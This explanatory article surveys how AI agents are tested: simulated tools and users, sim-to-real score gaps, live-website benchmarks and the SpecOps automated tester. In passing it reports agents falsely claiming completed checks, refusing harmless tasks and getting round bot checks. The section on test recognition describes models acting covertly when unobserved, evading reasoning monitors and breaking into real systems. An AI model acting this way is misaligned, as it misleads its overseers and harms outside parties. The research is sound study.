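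- With *p* = 0.72, the best result for a single change, *p*³ is about 0.37.

The steps of a real run are unlikely to be independent. Some tools are much easier to simulate than others, and if the hard calls are concentrated in certain runs, the other runs will stay correct more often than *p*³ suggests. Many errors, such as a slightly wrong timestamp on the draft, also won't affect the verdict. *EnvSimBench* can't measure these effects, because every sample starts from a correct state. *Gecko* (2026), another simulator, limits the buildup of errors by running the real tools at the end of each conversational turn and continuing from the state they produce. This works only if the tester has real tools to run, and having them removes much of the reason for simulating them.

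### How far to trust these numbers

Exact matching makes the models look worse than they are. In the password example, Qwen3.5 found all five items to update, but its state was counted as wrong only because it predicted a time about 34 seconds off. No model could have predicted the exact time, because the program reads it from the clock when it runs, and few testers would care about so small an error.

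Liu and colleagues report that, for six of the models, unpredictable values of this kind appear in 23–28% of the wrong states on samples with three or more changes. GPT-5.4 got about 19% of those samples right. If we generously assume that these values were the only mistakes in the states that contained them, ignoring them would more than double its score to about 42%, which is still less than half.

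Only 20 samples involve failed calls, and some of the groups with more than seven changes have just four to six samples, so a single answer can move their results by around 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues therefore made a larger set of 1,300 samples, with 100 for each number of changes from zero to 12. The models' accuracy again fell as the number of changes rose, from 53–81% with one change to 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five.

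The main results also come from models in non-thinking mode, which answered without reasoning first. In the supplementary run, where they did reason, the models still got only 19–25% of the changing states right, although working through a program's code is the sort of task where reasoning should help. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, and the others barely improved. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task beat all seven overall, but it was right on only about 27% of the samples where the state should change. Newer models may well do better.

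*EnvSimBench* gave its models the complete state and the tool's code, which made the test easier in one respect than an emulator's usual job. An emulator like ToolSimulator has only a description of the tool, a short account of the starting state and the history.

The best evidence on the other side is from Chuang and colleagues. Their tool simulator made something up in only 1.33% of runs, according to an LLM judge, and human reviewers considered 92% of 50 recorded states correct. These results are hard to reconcile with 10–23%, but the two studies measured different things. The human reviewers could ignore trivial differences that exact matching would penalise. Each of the 50 states was recorded just after a tool call, which may have been a lookup that changed nothing. *EnvSimBench* suggests that models almost always simulate such calls correctly. The scenarios also contained every fact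 the simulator needed. With only 50 states, the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. Even at 92% per step, about 22% of runs with three such steps would contain an error (0.92³ ≈ 0.78).

Emulation seems reasonable for tests that mostly read data, and for early exploration where a person will review each reported failure. It's poorly suited to tests that pass or fail based on the final state after several changes.

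### What code gets right, and what it leaves out

A programmed sandbox avoids most of these faults. The function that sends an email adds the message to the sent folder and then returns the confirmation, so the two agree unless the programmer made a mistake. For example, the MedAgentBench tool described earlier reports that it has written to a patient's record when it hasn't. But once someone fixes a bug like that, they can expect it to stay fixed. A programmed sandbox also keeps its record of what happened 40 steps ago, and it doesn't apply rules that nobody wrote, such as the one about latitudes. Debenedetti and colleagues also preferred code because they study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. In an emulated environment, the model that simulates the mailbox reads the same email and might follow the instructions too.

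A sandbox supports only the actions its programmers included. Debenedetti and colleagues chose AgentDojo's 74 tools by asking what the tasks required, so an agent that tries a sensible approach they hadn't thought of may not have the tool it needs. Yao and colleagues deliberately used the simplest database designs and rules they could, to keep everything consistent and make tasks easier to write. In their simulated shop, for instance, a customer can modify a pending order only once. Li, Choe and colleagues criticize earlier sandboxes for lacking email threads, permissions that files inherit from their folders, and limits on who can use which Slack channel. An agent could easily misunderstand a folder's permissions and share a file with the wrong people, but testing it in a sandbox without inherited permissions would not reveal this mistake.

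The data tend to be too clean as well. In AgentDojo, people and language models wrote the emails and calendar entries to fit a template, and people checked the models' output. For τ-bench, GPT-4 wrote code that generates the customers and orders. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) criticises benchmarks, including some that connect to real services, for such artificial starting states. A real inbox might contain emails from three people called David, a thread that no longer matches its subject line, and two versions of the Q3 projections. Testers can add some clutter, as *ClawsBench* does by surrounding the relevant items with irrelevant ones, but only the kinds they think of.

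*ClawEnvKit* argues that the differences between simulated and real services matter little. If a mock service accepts the same requests as Gmail and returns the same kinds of response, an agent that uses it correctly has shown that it could use Gmail. According to the paper, the remaining differences are that real services change over time and require more complicated logins, and neither affects the core skill of using tools.

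The main weakness of mock services is that they may not behave like the real ones. Li, Choe and colleagues recorded requests and responses from real accounts and compared their own mock services with them. They found and fixed 11 recurring types of bug, and documented 65 quirks in how the real services behave. Without those comparisons, the bugs would have remained in the mocks, and testers would have blamed agents for some of the resulting failures. Developers also have to repeat the comparison whenever a real service changes. Strands Agents promotes simulation to developers as an alternative to risky live calls, but still advises them to add targeted live tests for critical functions.

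The argument also applies only to agents that call tools through code. ProxyAI, which works through a screen, has to find the reply button, wait for the page to load and notice if a pop-up covers the text. An imitation of Gmail's programming interface has no buttons or pop-ups, so testing ProxyAI would require imitating Gmail's web pages as well, or using the real Gmail.

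## How well results in simulation predict results in real use

A simulated inbox can differ from Gmail in many ways without misleading a tester, provided that agents succeed and fail at the same tasks in both. What matters is how much an agent's score changes between the two. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take a definition from robotics, where engineers have long trained machines in simulators:

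*G*(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Here π is the agent, ψₛ is its score in simulation, ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in the real environment, and *G* is the sim-to-real gap. An agent that passes 80% of tasks in simulation and 65% of the same tasks in real use has a gap of 15 percentage points. A negative gap means the simulation was harder than the real environment, which can happen when a simulator rejects valid calls.

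The difference between the two scores is *G* only if the tasks, the harness and the oracle stay the same. Because *G* is an average, it can be zero even if the simulation makes half the tasks far too easy and the rest far too hard.

### Four sources of the gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues divide the causes of the gap into four groups, which match the parts of a Markov decision process.

- **Observation (what the agent sees).** Most tests use English requests. When a user writes in Chinese, an agent may choose the right tool but copy a Chinese value into a field where the software expects an English one. In results that Liu, Chen and colleagues cite, the error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese for GPT-5, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B.
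- **Action (what the agent can do).** A test usually offers a tidy set of tools. A real installation may offer two tools with the same name, one of which has the wrong arguments, and the agent has to work out which one to call.
- **Transition (how the environment responds).** Simulated tools tend to answer at once and in full. Real ones time out or return half a reply, and an agent that has only seen clean replies may give up instead of trying again.
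- **Reward (what counts as success).** A test may check only whether the answer is right, while the user also cares about the delay and the bill. An agent that always picks a slow, expensive tool would pass the test and still annoy its user.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured which of the four types of disturbance reduces accuracy most. They altered 199 single-step tasks in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure, such as two servers that registered the same tool name and froze OpenAI's agent software. Across 21 mostly small models, typos and paraphrases reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Tool errors reduced it by about 30%, and misleading tool names and descriptions, which they count under reward, reduced it by about 40%.

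None of the 22 disturbances changes the language of the request, so the small effect of observation doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for Chinese. The figure for tool errors isn't an estimate of *G*, because the first call fails in every tool-error test. If the first call failed in one real task out of 20, the same weakness would reduce accuracy by about 1.5% (0.05 × 30%). To estimate the gap from a stress test like this, a tester also needs to know how often each disturbance occurs in real use.

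### Replacing simulated users with people

The best direct measurements of the gap between simulation and real use concern simulated users. Two research groups had people play the customer in τ-bench instead of a language model. They kept the agent, the tasks and the simulated database the same, which isolates the effect of the user.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, its success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Some of this difference may come from Sonnet 4.5 having seen the benchmark in training.

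They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person played the customer in four tasks from a pool of 18. The pool had three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

To stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues calculate

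ECE = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

where *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. (ECE stands for "expected calibration error".) The simulated average is 50% by design, because the six levels are equally represented. This makes it possible to set *G* beside the ECE.

| Participants | Success with people | *G* (50% minus success with people) | ECE |
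|---|---|---|---|
| US, all | 45.2% | 4.8 points | 15.1 points |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 points | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 10.6 points | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 3.8 points | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 6.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 6.3 points | 17.6 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation's average success rate was almost exactly right, but its estimate at a typical difficulty level was off by nearly 12 points. Among all US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks with a 0% success rate in simulation, and in 39.0% on tasks with a 60% rate. The simulation therefore underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

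Part of this pattern is probably an artefact of measuring difficulty with only five runs. An agent that really solves a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and it would then look better in any later trial, even with the same simulated user. This could explain some of the agent's unexpected successes on tasks it never solved in simulation. It can't easily explain why the agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, since both groups of US participants drew on the same tasks. That difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

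For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 451 people, all 165 τ-bench tasks, and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of participants covered the full set of tasks, and 31 language models then played the same customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, so *G* was as high as 14.2 points. The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people, but not with four models specially trained to imitate users or play roles. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those four models' difficulty in following the instructions.

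Simulated customers are easier to serve, possibly because they write differently from people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address and order number at the start, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. An agent tested on simulated customers therefore seldom has to ask for the information it needs.

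However, people also disagree with each other. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared their groups of participants using the same kind of calibration error and found an error of 8.1 points. The best simulated user on this measure, GPT-4o, had an error of 9.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from the human figure given the uncertainty. GPT-5.1 had an error of 17.2. A tester could therefore do reasonably well with a carefully chosen simulator, but would need data from people to choose it, since a more capable model isn't reliably better. Prompting may not help either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, instructions based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

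The participants in both studies were also acting as customers, based on written descriptions of what the customer wanted. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% in simulation. Some of the human participants misunderstood their instructions or only partly followed them. Real customers know what they want without reading a description, although they have less patience and more at stake. The scores from human participants are better evidence about real use than the simulated scores, but they don't measure it.

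Zhou, Sun and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded, which bears on the reward part of the gap. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs that τ-bench marked as passes. The participants may have been wrong in some cases, because they could see the conversation but not the database. An agent that falsely claimed to have issued a refund could have satisfied them. τ-bench also passes correct refusals, which can leave a customer unhappy. Still, a τ-bench score is a poor predictor of how many customers would say they got what they wanted.

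Caban offers a rough heuristic for combining such problems, in which a benchmark's validity is at most the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulation and its judging. If these are 70%, 80% and 75% valid, the benchmark is at most 42% valid. The heuristic is a useful warning against checking only one part of a test, but it doesn't predict the error in a score, because an overly helpful simulated customer can raise the score while an overly strict check lowers it.

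*Neo* (Wang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated testing system that uses simulated users. eBay engineers used it to test a chatbot that answers sellers' questions about payments. One model writes the seller's messages, guided by settings for topic, mood and the chance of a follow-up question, and another decides whether each reply is acceptable. Neo produced 180 questions in about 45 minutes, compared with about 16 hours for six human testers. In a separate security test, people broke the chatbot's safeguards with 7 of 120 hostile questions and Neo with 4 of 120, too few successes to show which was better. About 32% of Neo's longer conversations contained abrupt or unnatural follow-ups. Neo seems useful for finding faults, since a developer can check each one, but its pass rate would have the same problems that the τ-bench studies found.

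### Scores on live websites

ClawBench runs its 153 tasks, such as ordering food or applying for a job, on public websites rather than in simulated applications. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models the same harness, OpenClaw, and up to 30 minutes per task.

| Model | Tasks passed | Median tool calls per run | Runs that timed out without passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 17.0% |
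| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 5.2% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.2% |

There were 68 tasks that no model passed. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, so 33.3% is a result from early 2026, and current agents may score higher.

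The models failed for very different reasons. GPT-5.4's median run sent no web requests, so in at least half of its runs it can't have met any obstacle on a website. Its 6.5% result mostly reflects giving up early in this harness. GLM-5, by contrast, often kept going until time ran out.

Zhang and colleagues closely read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs, some of which had more than one fault. Anti-bot defences stopped eight runs. In seven, the agent completed most of the task but stopped before the final submission. In one of these, it put a cleanser and a serum in the basket, went to the checkout, and stopped halfway through typing the street address. Five runs got stuck at login or signup, four chose the wrong version of a product, three got caught in loops, and two contained made-up details such as a phone number. Zhang and colleagues also mention agents that refused harmless tasks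 on safety grounds, but refusals aren't a category in this sample, so it is unclear how much they matter.

Obstacles can also lead an agent to depart from its instructions. GLM-5 was told to apply for a rental flat through Zillow, where it met a bot check. It recognised the check, tried to get past it, and then switched to another rental site.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong results on existing web-agent benchmarks do not transfer to everyday tasks on live sites. As a statement about scores, this is right. But it would be a mistake to read the difference as the sim-to-real gap, because the tasks differ too. Let *A* be the tasks in a sandbox benchmark and *B* the tasks in ClawBench, with *S* for a score in simulation and *R* for a score in reality. Then

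*S*(*A*) − *R*(*B*) = [*S*(*A*) − *R*(*A*)] + [*R*(*A*) − *R*(*B*)]

The first bracket is *G*. The second is how much harder ClawBench's tasks are than the sandbox tasks when both run on real sites. It could be large, because ClawBench deliberately collects long tasks that involve filling in forms. Nobody has measured either bracket.

The sample of failures gives a rough idea of how much the live setting adds to the failure rate. Bot defences are the clearest example of something a sandbox lacks. If they caused the same share of all Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures as in the sample (8 in 26), and it would have passed all of those tasks without them, its score would rise from 33% to about 54%. The sample is small, though, and the model would probably have failed some of those tasks anyway. Most of the other faults, such as choosing the wrong product or stopping before the last click, could have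 happened on a good copy of the same website.

Scores can differ widely between two benchmarks even when both use live websites. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. People checked every run, and the best of six agents, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks. WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also agreed poorly with human judgments.

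Later scores on Online-Mind2Web are hard to compare with that 61%. The highest in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is 42.3%, for GPT-5 in a different harness. The websites also change. Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong bot protection from their tasks, yet *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in its experiments. A drop in the score between those dates could just as well mean that more websites blocked agents as that agents got worse at the tasks.

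### The same tasks in both settings

Measuring *G* properly requires running the same agent on the same tasks in simulation and in reality. Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this for household robots in *RobotAgentBench*. They rebuilt a real home in a simulator and tested three systems on matched tasks in both, with 30 trials per task in each setting. Two are models that turn camera images into movements. The third is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which used GPT-6 Astra to write programs that control the robot.

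| System | Average score, simulated | Average score, real | *G* | Open-ended chores, simulated | Open-ended chores, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34.2 | 31.9 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 | 8.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Average scores were slightly lower in the real home than in simulation and the ranking stayed the same, but some individual scores changed more. InternVLA-A1.5's score for coping with disturbances, such as a person moving an object, fell from 42.7 to 30.0, while Codex recovered from failures slightly better. On open-ended chores such as preparing dinner, the two weaker systems swapped places, although both scored so low that this may be due to chance.

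These gaps are probably close to the smallest a simulation can achieve, because Mao and colleagues measured the rooms, had people check the copy against the original, and replayed real movements in the simulator until the results matched. Few mock inboxes have been checked this carefully against real ones.

There doesn't seem to be an equivalent study of software agents that reports matched scores on a simulated application and the real one. The τ-bench studies come closest, but they change only the user and leave the shop's database simulated. Wang, Niu and colleagues compare real and imitation tools, but they measure the tools' accuracy, not its effect on an agent's score.

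Other work shows that skills learned on replicas of websites carry over to the originals. *Fara-1.5* (2026) built replicas of four websites, including GitHub and Allrecipes, and trained a model on recordings of agents using them. The model did better on the live sites than a control model trained on material from elsewhere, which suggests that the replicas resembled the real sites in useful ways. The result doesn't measure *G*, however, because an agent can learn something useful from a replica and still score much higher there than on the original.

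Developers are also making simulated websites more realistic. The generated websites in *WebForge* (2026) use images and product details from real sites, and include pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. *WebHarbor* describes replicas of 153 real websites, built by 57 volunteers and their coding agents over about five months. The work needed people because the coding agents often overlooked faults in the replicas. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 replicas had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing.

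WebHarbor's replicas would make a matched comparison possible, since they cover all 15 WebVoyager sites and started from the original tasks. The tester would first have to drop the live tasks that no longer work, about 22% by WebHarbor's count, and then decide how to count tasks that bot detection blocks. That decision could affect the result more than anything else. Suppose an agent passes 80% of tasks on the replicas and 80% of the live tasks it can reach, but websites block 38% of the live tasks. If blocked tasks count as failures, its live score is about 50% and the gap is about 30 points. If the tester leaves them out, there is no gap. Counting them as failures is right for a user who wants the job done, while leaving them out better measures how well the replicas imitate the sites.

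### When the model recognises the test

Results in simulation and real use can differ because of the environment, the user or the scoring, but the agent itself may also behave differently if the model recognises a test. For example, if the inbox contains three messages, all from addresses at example.com, the model may infer that nobody will read its reply. It could then be more careful than usual because it expects to be graded, or less careful because it expects no consequences. Either way, the test measures behaviour that users won't see, even if the simulated mail program works perfectly.

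Models could already spot many tests in 2025. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

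Recognising a test can also change what a model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested than when they were not. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. A model that recognises a safety test could therefore look safer than it is.

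*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases that year in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The belief that it was only a test seems to have made the models more dangerous, although their instructions encouraged that belief.

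Awareness of being tested may be harder to control for in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows how much its scores would change in real use. But testers often look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning, which works only if the model writes down what it has noticed.

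A model probably has less reason to change its behaviour on ordinary tasks than in a safety test, but there is little direct evidence about ordinary tasks. Using a real application removes some of the clues that a task is a test, such as error messages that Gmail would never produce, but not the clues in the data. A new Gmail account that holds one message from David and one file of Q3 projections doesn't look like one that a person really uses.

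## A fully automated test on real applications, step by step

SpecOps prepares Gmail accounts of this kind with very little human help. A person supplies the agent's documentation and names a feature to test, such as replying to an email. SpecOps then writes the test, fills the account, operates the agent and reports any bugs. Ahmed and colleagues, most of them at Purdue University, presented the system at a software engineering conference in April 2026. They describe it as the first fully automated end-to-end tester for agents that people use as finished products.

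Six language-model "specialists" share the work over four phases. In the experiment, all six used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they differed only in their instructions, their tools and the information they received.

| Phase | Specialists | Input | Output | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test generation | Test Architect, Test Analyst | A feature and the agent's documentation | A setup plan, a request and the expected behaviour | Tests that no agent could pass, or that accept only one valid path |
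| Environment setup | Infrastructure Manager | The setup plan | A filled account or folder, and a test adapted to it | Blaming the agent for an email that never arrived |
| Execution | Engineer | The adapted request | Screen captures of the run | A request that never reaches the agent |
| Validation | Investigator, Judge | The captures, the expected behaviour and the account after the run | A list of bugs | Believing the agent's own report |

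### Writing the test and filling the inbox

The Test Architect drafts what the inbox must contain, what to ask the agent, and what a correct result looks like. Its guidelines focus on the request, which should sound natural and include everything the agent needs. In the draft for the email feature, the correct result is for the agent to reply to David's message of 12 May with the Q3 projections.

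The Test Analyst reviews the draft with broader guidelines. It also checks whether the next phase can create this inbox, and whether the expected behaviour covers everything that matters and allows for every valid path. This review revealed the missing projections. Developers often have a language model review its own output, and Ahmed and colleagues found that this worked better when the draft and the review had different guidelines.

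The Infrastructure Manager then creates the inbox using a single function, which sends a new message to the test account from one fixed domain. It has no access to the inbox through code, so it can't give a message an old date or send one from David's company address. For file tests, it has a command line without administrator rights. It reads the result of each call, and if part of the plan is impossible, it changes the request and the expected behaviour to fit what it can create.

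In the example, it wrote David's message, sent it to the Gmail account and made up plausible projections. The request that reached ProxyAI included these figures, beginning "Reply to David's email from yesterday with Q3 projections, which are...". This makes the task possible, but also easier, because the agent only has to find David's message and doesn't have to look for the figures in a file or an older email.

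The word "yesterday" is a problem too. The function can't backdate a message, so the request is accurate only if the agent runs the day after the setup. The paper doesn't explain how the test ensures this. If the agent ran on the same day as the setup and took the request literally, it would find no such email.

Because SpecOps has so few tools, it doesn't depend on Gmail's programming interface. The same function would work with any mail provider.

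### Operating the agent and looking for bugs

The Engineer opens ProxyAI in a browser and types the request. It uses a keyboard and mouse because the agents in the experiment have no common programming interface. They include a website, a browser extension, and a command-line program, but all of them appear on a screen. The keyboard tool checks that the typed text has appeared, and if it hasn't, prompts the Engineer to select an input field and try again. The mouse tool finds its target by the text on it. If the same text appears in several places, the Engineer specifies which one by position.

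After that, the Engineer only monitors the run, and SpecOps captures the screen whenever it changes. For most finished products, an outsider can see what the agent is doing only on the screen. Anything the agent does without showing it there will be missing from these captures.

The Investigator fills some of that gap. If the agent could have changed something, the Investigator opens the account, finds the sent reply in David's thread, and writes a description of it. The Judge compares this description and the screen captures with the expected behaviour. It looks for unreasonable deviations, false reports to the user, unreasonable requests for help, and anything that made the result incomplete or worse. Before deciding, it writes and answers its own questions about the evidence.

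These criteria are deliberately broad, so the Judge could report "[your name]" as a fault in the quality of the reply even though the expected behaviour didn't mention a signature.

### Two other ways to automate the same test

Ahmed and colleagues compare SpecOps with two simpler approaches, and the Open Interpreter backup bug shows how each of those two can fail. When asked to back up a folder called "projects", Open Interpreter looks in the wrong directory and reports that the folder doesn't exist.

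The simpler of the two, a script that a language model writes in advance, crashes here because it has no instruction for the error. A programmer who already knew about the bug could add one, but would then have little need for the test.

AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that plans and acts in a loop, can respond to errors. It began with a correct plan and sent Open Interpreter the request. When the error came back, AutoGPT treated it as a problem to solve and tried to copy the folder itself. If it had succeeded, a later check of the folder could have counted the backup as Open Interpreter's work. A general-purpose agent should normally work around errors to finish a task, but doing so here invalidates the test.

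SpecOps avoids the confusion by giving each specialist a smaller job. The Engineer only has to deliver the request and record what follows, so it doesn't have to deal with the missing folder. The Investigator then finds no backup, and the Judge reports a bug because the expected result includes one.

Similar mistakes recurred in the full experiment. Some scripts reported their own programming errors as bugs in the agent, and AutoGPT often tried to fix an agent's errors instead of reporting them.

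### Results of the 99 tests

The experiment covered five agents, with one test for each feature. People then reviewed every run and decided which reported bugs were real and which bugs SpecOps had missed.

| Agent under test | Tests | True bugs reported | False reports | Bugs missed | Cost per test | Minutes per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxyAI (commercial web agent, email) | 17 | 28 | 3 | 5 | $1.06 | 11.4 |
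| Self-Operating Computer (desktop agent, email) | 17 | 47 | 4 | 14 | $1.58 | 12.4 |
| TaxyAI (browser extension, email) | 16 | 53 | 1 | 7 | $0.77 | 8.3 |
| Open Interpreter (command line, files) | 20 | 13 | 1 | 0 | $0.42 | 5.0 |
| Autonomous HR Chatbot (questions about staff and policy) | 29 | 23 | 6 | 0 | $0.20 | 3.7 |
| All | 99 | 164 | 15 | 26 | $0.73 | 7.6 |

Precision is the share of reported bugs that were real, and recall is the share of real bugs in the runs that SpecOps reported:

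precision = 164 / (164 + 15) ≈ 0.92

recall = 164 / (164 + 26) ≈ 0.86

Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.89. All 26 missed bugs came from the three email agents, for which recall was 83%.

SpecOps delivered its request to the agent in all 99 tests, compared with 49.5% for the scripts and 11.1% for AutoGPT. The scripts reported 13 true bugs and 58 false ones, and AutoGPT reported no bugs. Half of the false reports came from tests in which the agent never received the request. The scripts also lacked 90 necessary checks, often because they relied on the agent's own report instead of looking at the account or folder.

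Delivery explains only part of the difference, because SpecOps was also much better at recognising bugs once they had happened, at least for Self-Operating Computer. The scripts delivered their request to this agent in 12 of 17 tests, and about as many bugs appeared per delivered request as with SpecOps (3.2 compared with 3.6). But the scripts reported only 11 of those 38 bugs (29%), while SpecOps reported 47 of 61 (77%).

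The testing model cost about $72 for all 99 tests, or $0.73 per test, and the tests took 12.5 hours in total. By comparison, each OSWorld task took almost five hours of human work. The $72 excludes the cost of the agents under test, such as ProxyAI's subscription of $20 a month. This price is not typical of testing with an agent. Engineers at Slack, who ran more than 200 agent-driven end-to-end tests, report that each run cost $15–30 and took over ten minutes. They still see a use for such tests because the tests can be highly reliable.

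### When the setup fails

If the setup fails and David's message never arrives, the agent can't reply to it, and a tester that overlooks the failed setup will wrongly report a bug in the agent. Ahmed and colleagues therefore broke 20 setups on purpose by disconnecting the internet, using up the storage space, or making the setup functions time out. In these tests, the Infrastructure Manager read the error message, tried again several times, and then abandoned the test without reporting a bug.

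Those cases are easy because each failure produces an error message. Suppose instead that Gmail puts David's message in the spam folder. The function still reports success, and the Infrastructure Manager has no direct access to the inbox. The 20 broken setups include no silent failures like this. In the main experiment, human reviewers counted all 510 setup steps as successful, so silent failures were probably rare, but most of those steps were as simple as sending an email or creating a file.

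More ambitious setups go wrong more often. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had coding agents install 200 real applications and fill them with data, including radiology software with real scans. Without supervision, the agents stopped early, used placeholder data, left programs on the wrong screen, or claimed to have checked things they hadn't. The researchers therefore required screenshots and logs, and had a second agent, the auditor, inspect them. In a comparison on ten applications, an auditor that used a different model from the setup agent found 2.1 more problems per environment than one that used the same model, although both found all the critical ones. In a laboratory system, only the auditor with a different model noticed that the patient data were invented, even though comments in the code credited real sources.

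A cheaper model then generated further tasks in bulk, without running the software. The starting state matched the task 88.9% of the time when the model had examples from an agent that had run the software, and 55.2% of the time when it didn't. Aggarwal and colleagues filter out the mismatches automatically. Still, about one setup in nine was wrong even with examples, so SpecOps's perfect record is probably due in good part to how little it had to set up.

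### Why 86% recall is not 86% of the bugs

The recall of 0.86 counts only bugs that appeared during the tests. If the tests bring out a share *t* of an agent's bugs, and the tester reports a share *r* of those, then

share of all bugs found = *t* × *r*

The experiment measures *r*, the share of triggered bugs that SpecOps found, but *t*, the share of all bugs that the tests triggered, is unknown. SpecOps found 43% of all bugs if the tests triggered half of them, and 17% if they triggered a fifth.

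The results suggest that *t* depends heavily on how the tester writes its tests. All three testers worked from the same list of features, but 190 bugs appeared with SpecOps, 44 with the scripts and 11 with AutoGPT. Differences in delivery explain some of this gap, but not for the HR chatbot, where 17 requests from the scripts triggered no bugs and 29 from SpecOps triggered 23. SpecOps ran each test only once, so it had a 75% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one run out of four.

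To measure *t*, a tester needs agents or applications with known bugs. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an automatic tester, AgentEval, and evaluates it with planted faults. AgentEval's judge detected an average of 74.3 out of 89 faults planted in records of conversations, or 83%. This figure is close to SpecOps's recall and also measures *r*, because the faults were already in the records. Faults planted in the agents themselves are a better test of *t*. AgentEval detected most of the faults in the agents' instructions but missed some faulty tools because the agent worked out the right value from the context.

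*A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (2026) compares the findings of its automatic tester, MATester, with the open issues of 12 agents. Using existing bugs is more realistic than planting faults, although a list of open issues is also incomplete.

In *GUITestScape*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 508 known defects in 61 Android applications and had agents look for them. The applications are not LLM agents, but testing them is similar work. The paper separates three ways to miss a defect: the tester never reaches the right screen, reaches it but doesn't do what triggers the defect, or triggers the defect but doesn't notice it. Noticing was the main difficulty, and the best model's recall at that stage was 57% in a comparison that included GPT-6 Astra.

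Chen and colleagues also criticise SpecOps for neglecting visual defects such as garbled text or overlapping buttons. This gap would be serious in a tool for testing Android applications, but it matters less for SpecOps because a broken icon in Gmail isn't a defect in ProxyAI. ProxyAI's own interface could still have such defects.

### How much a generated checklist misses

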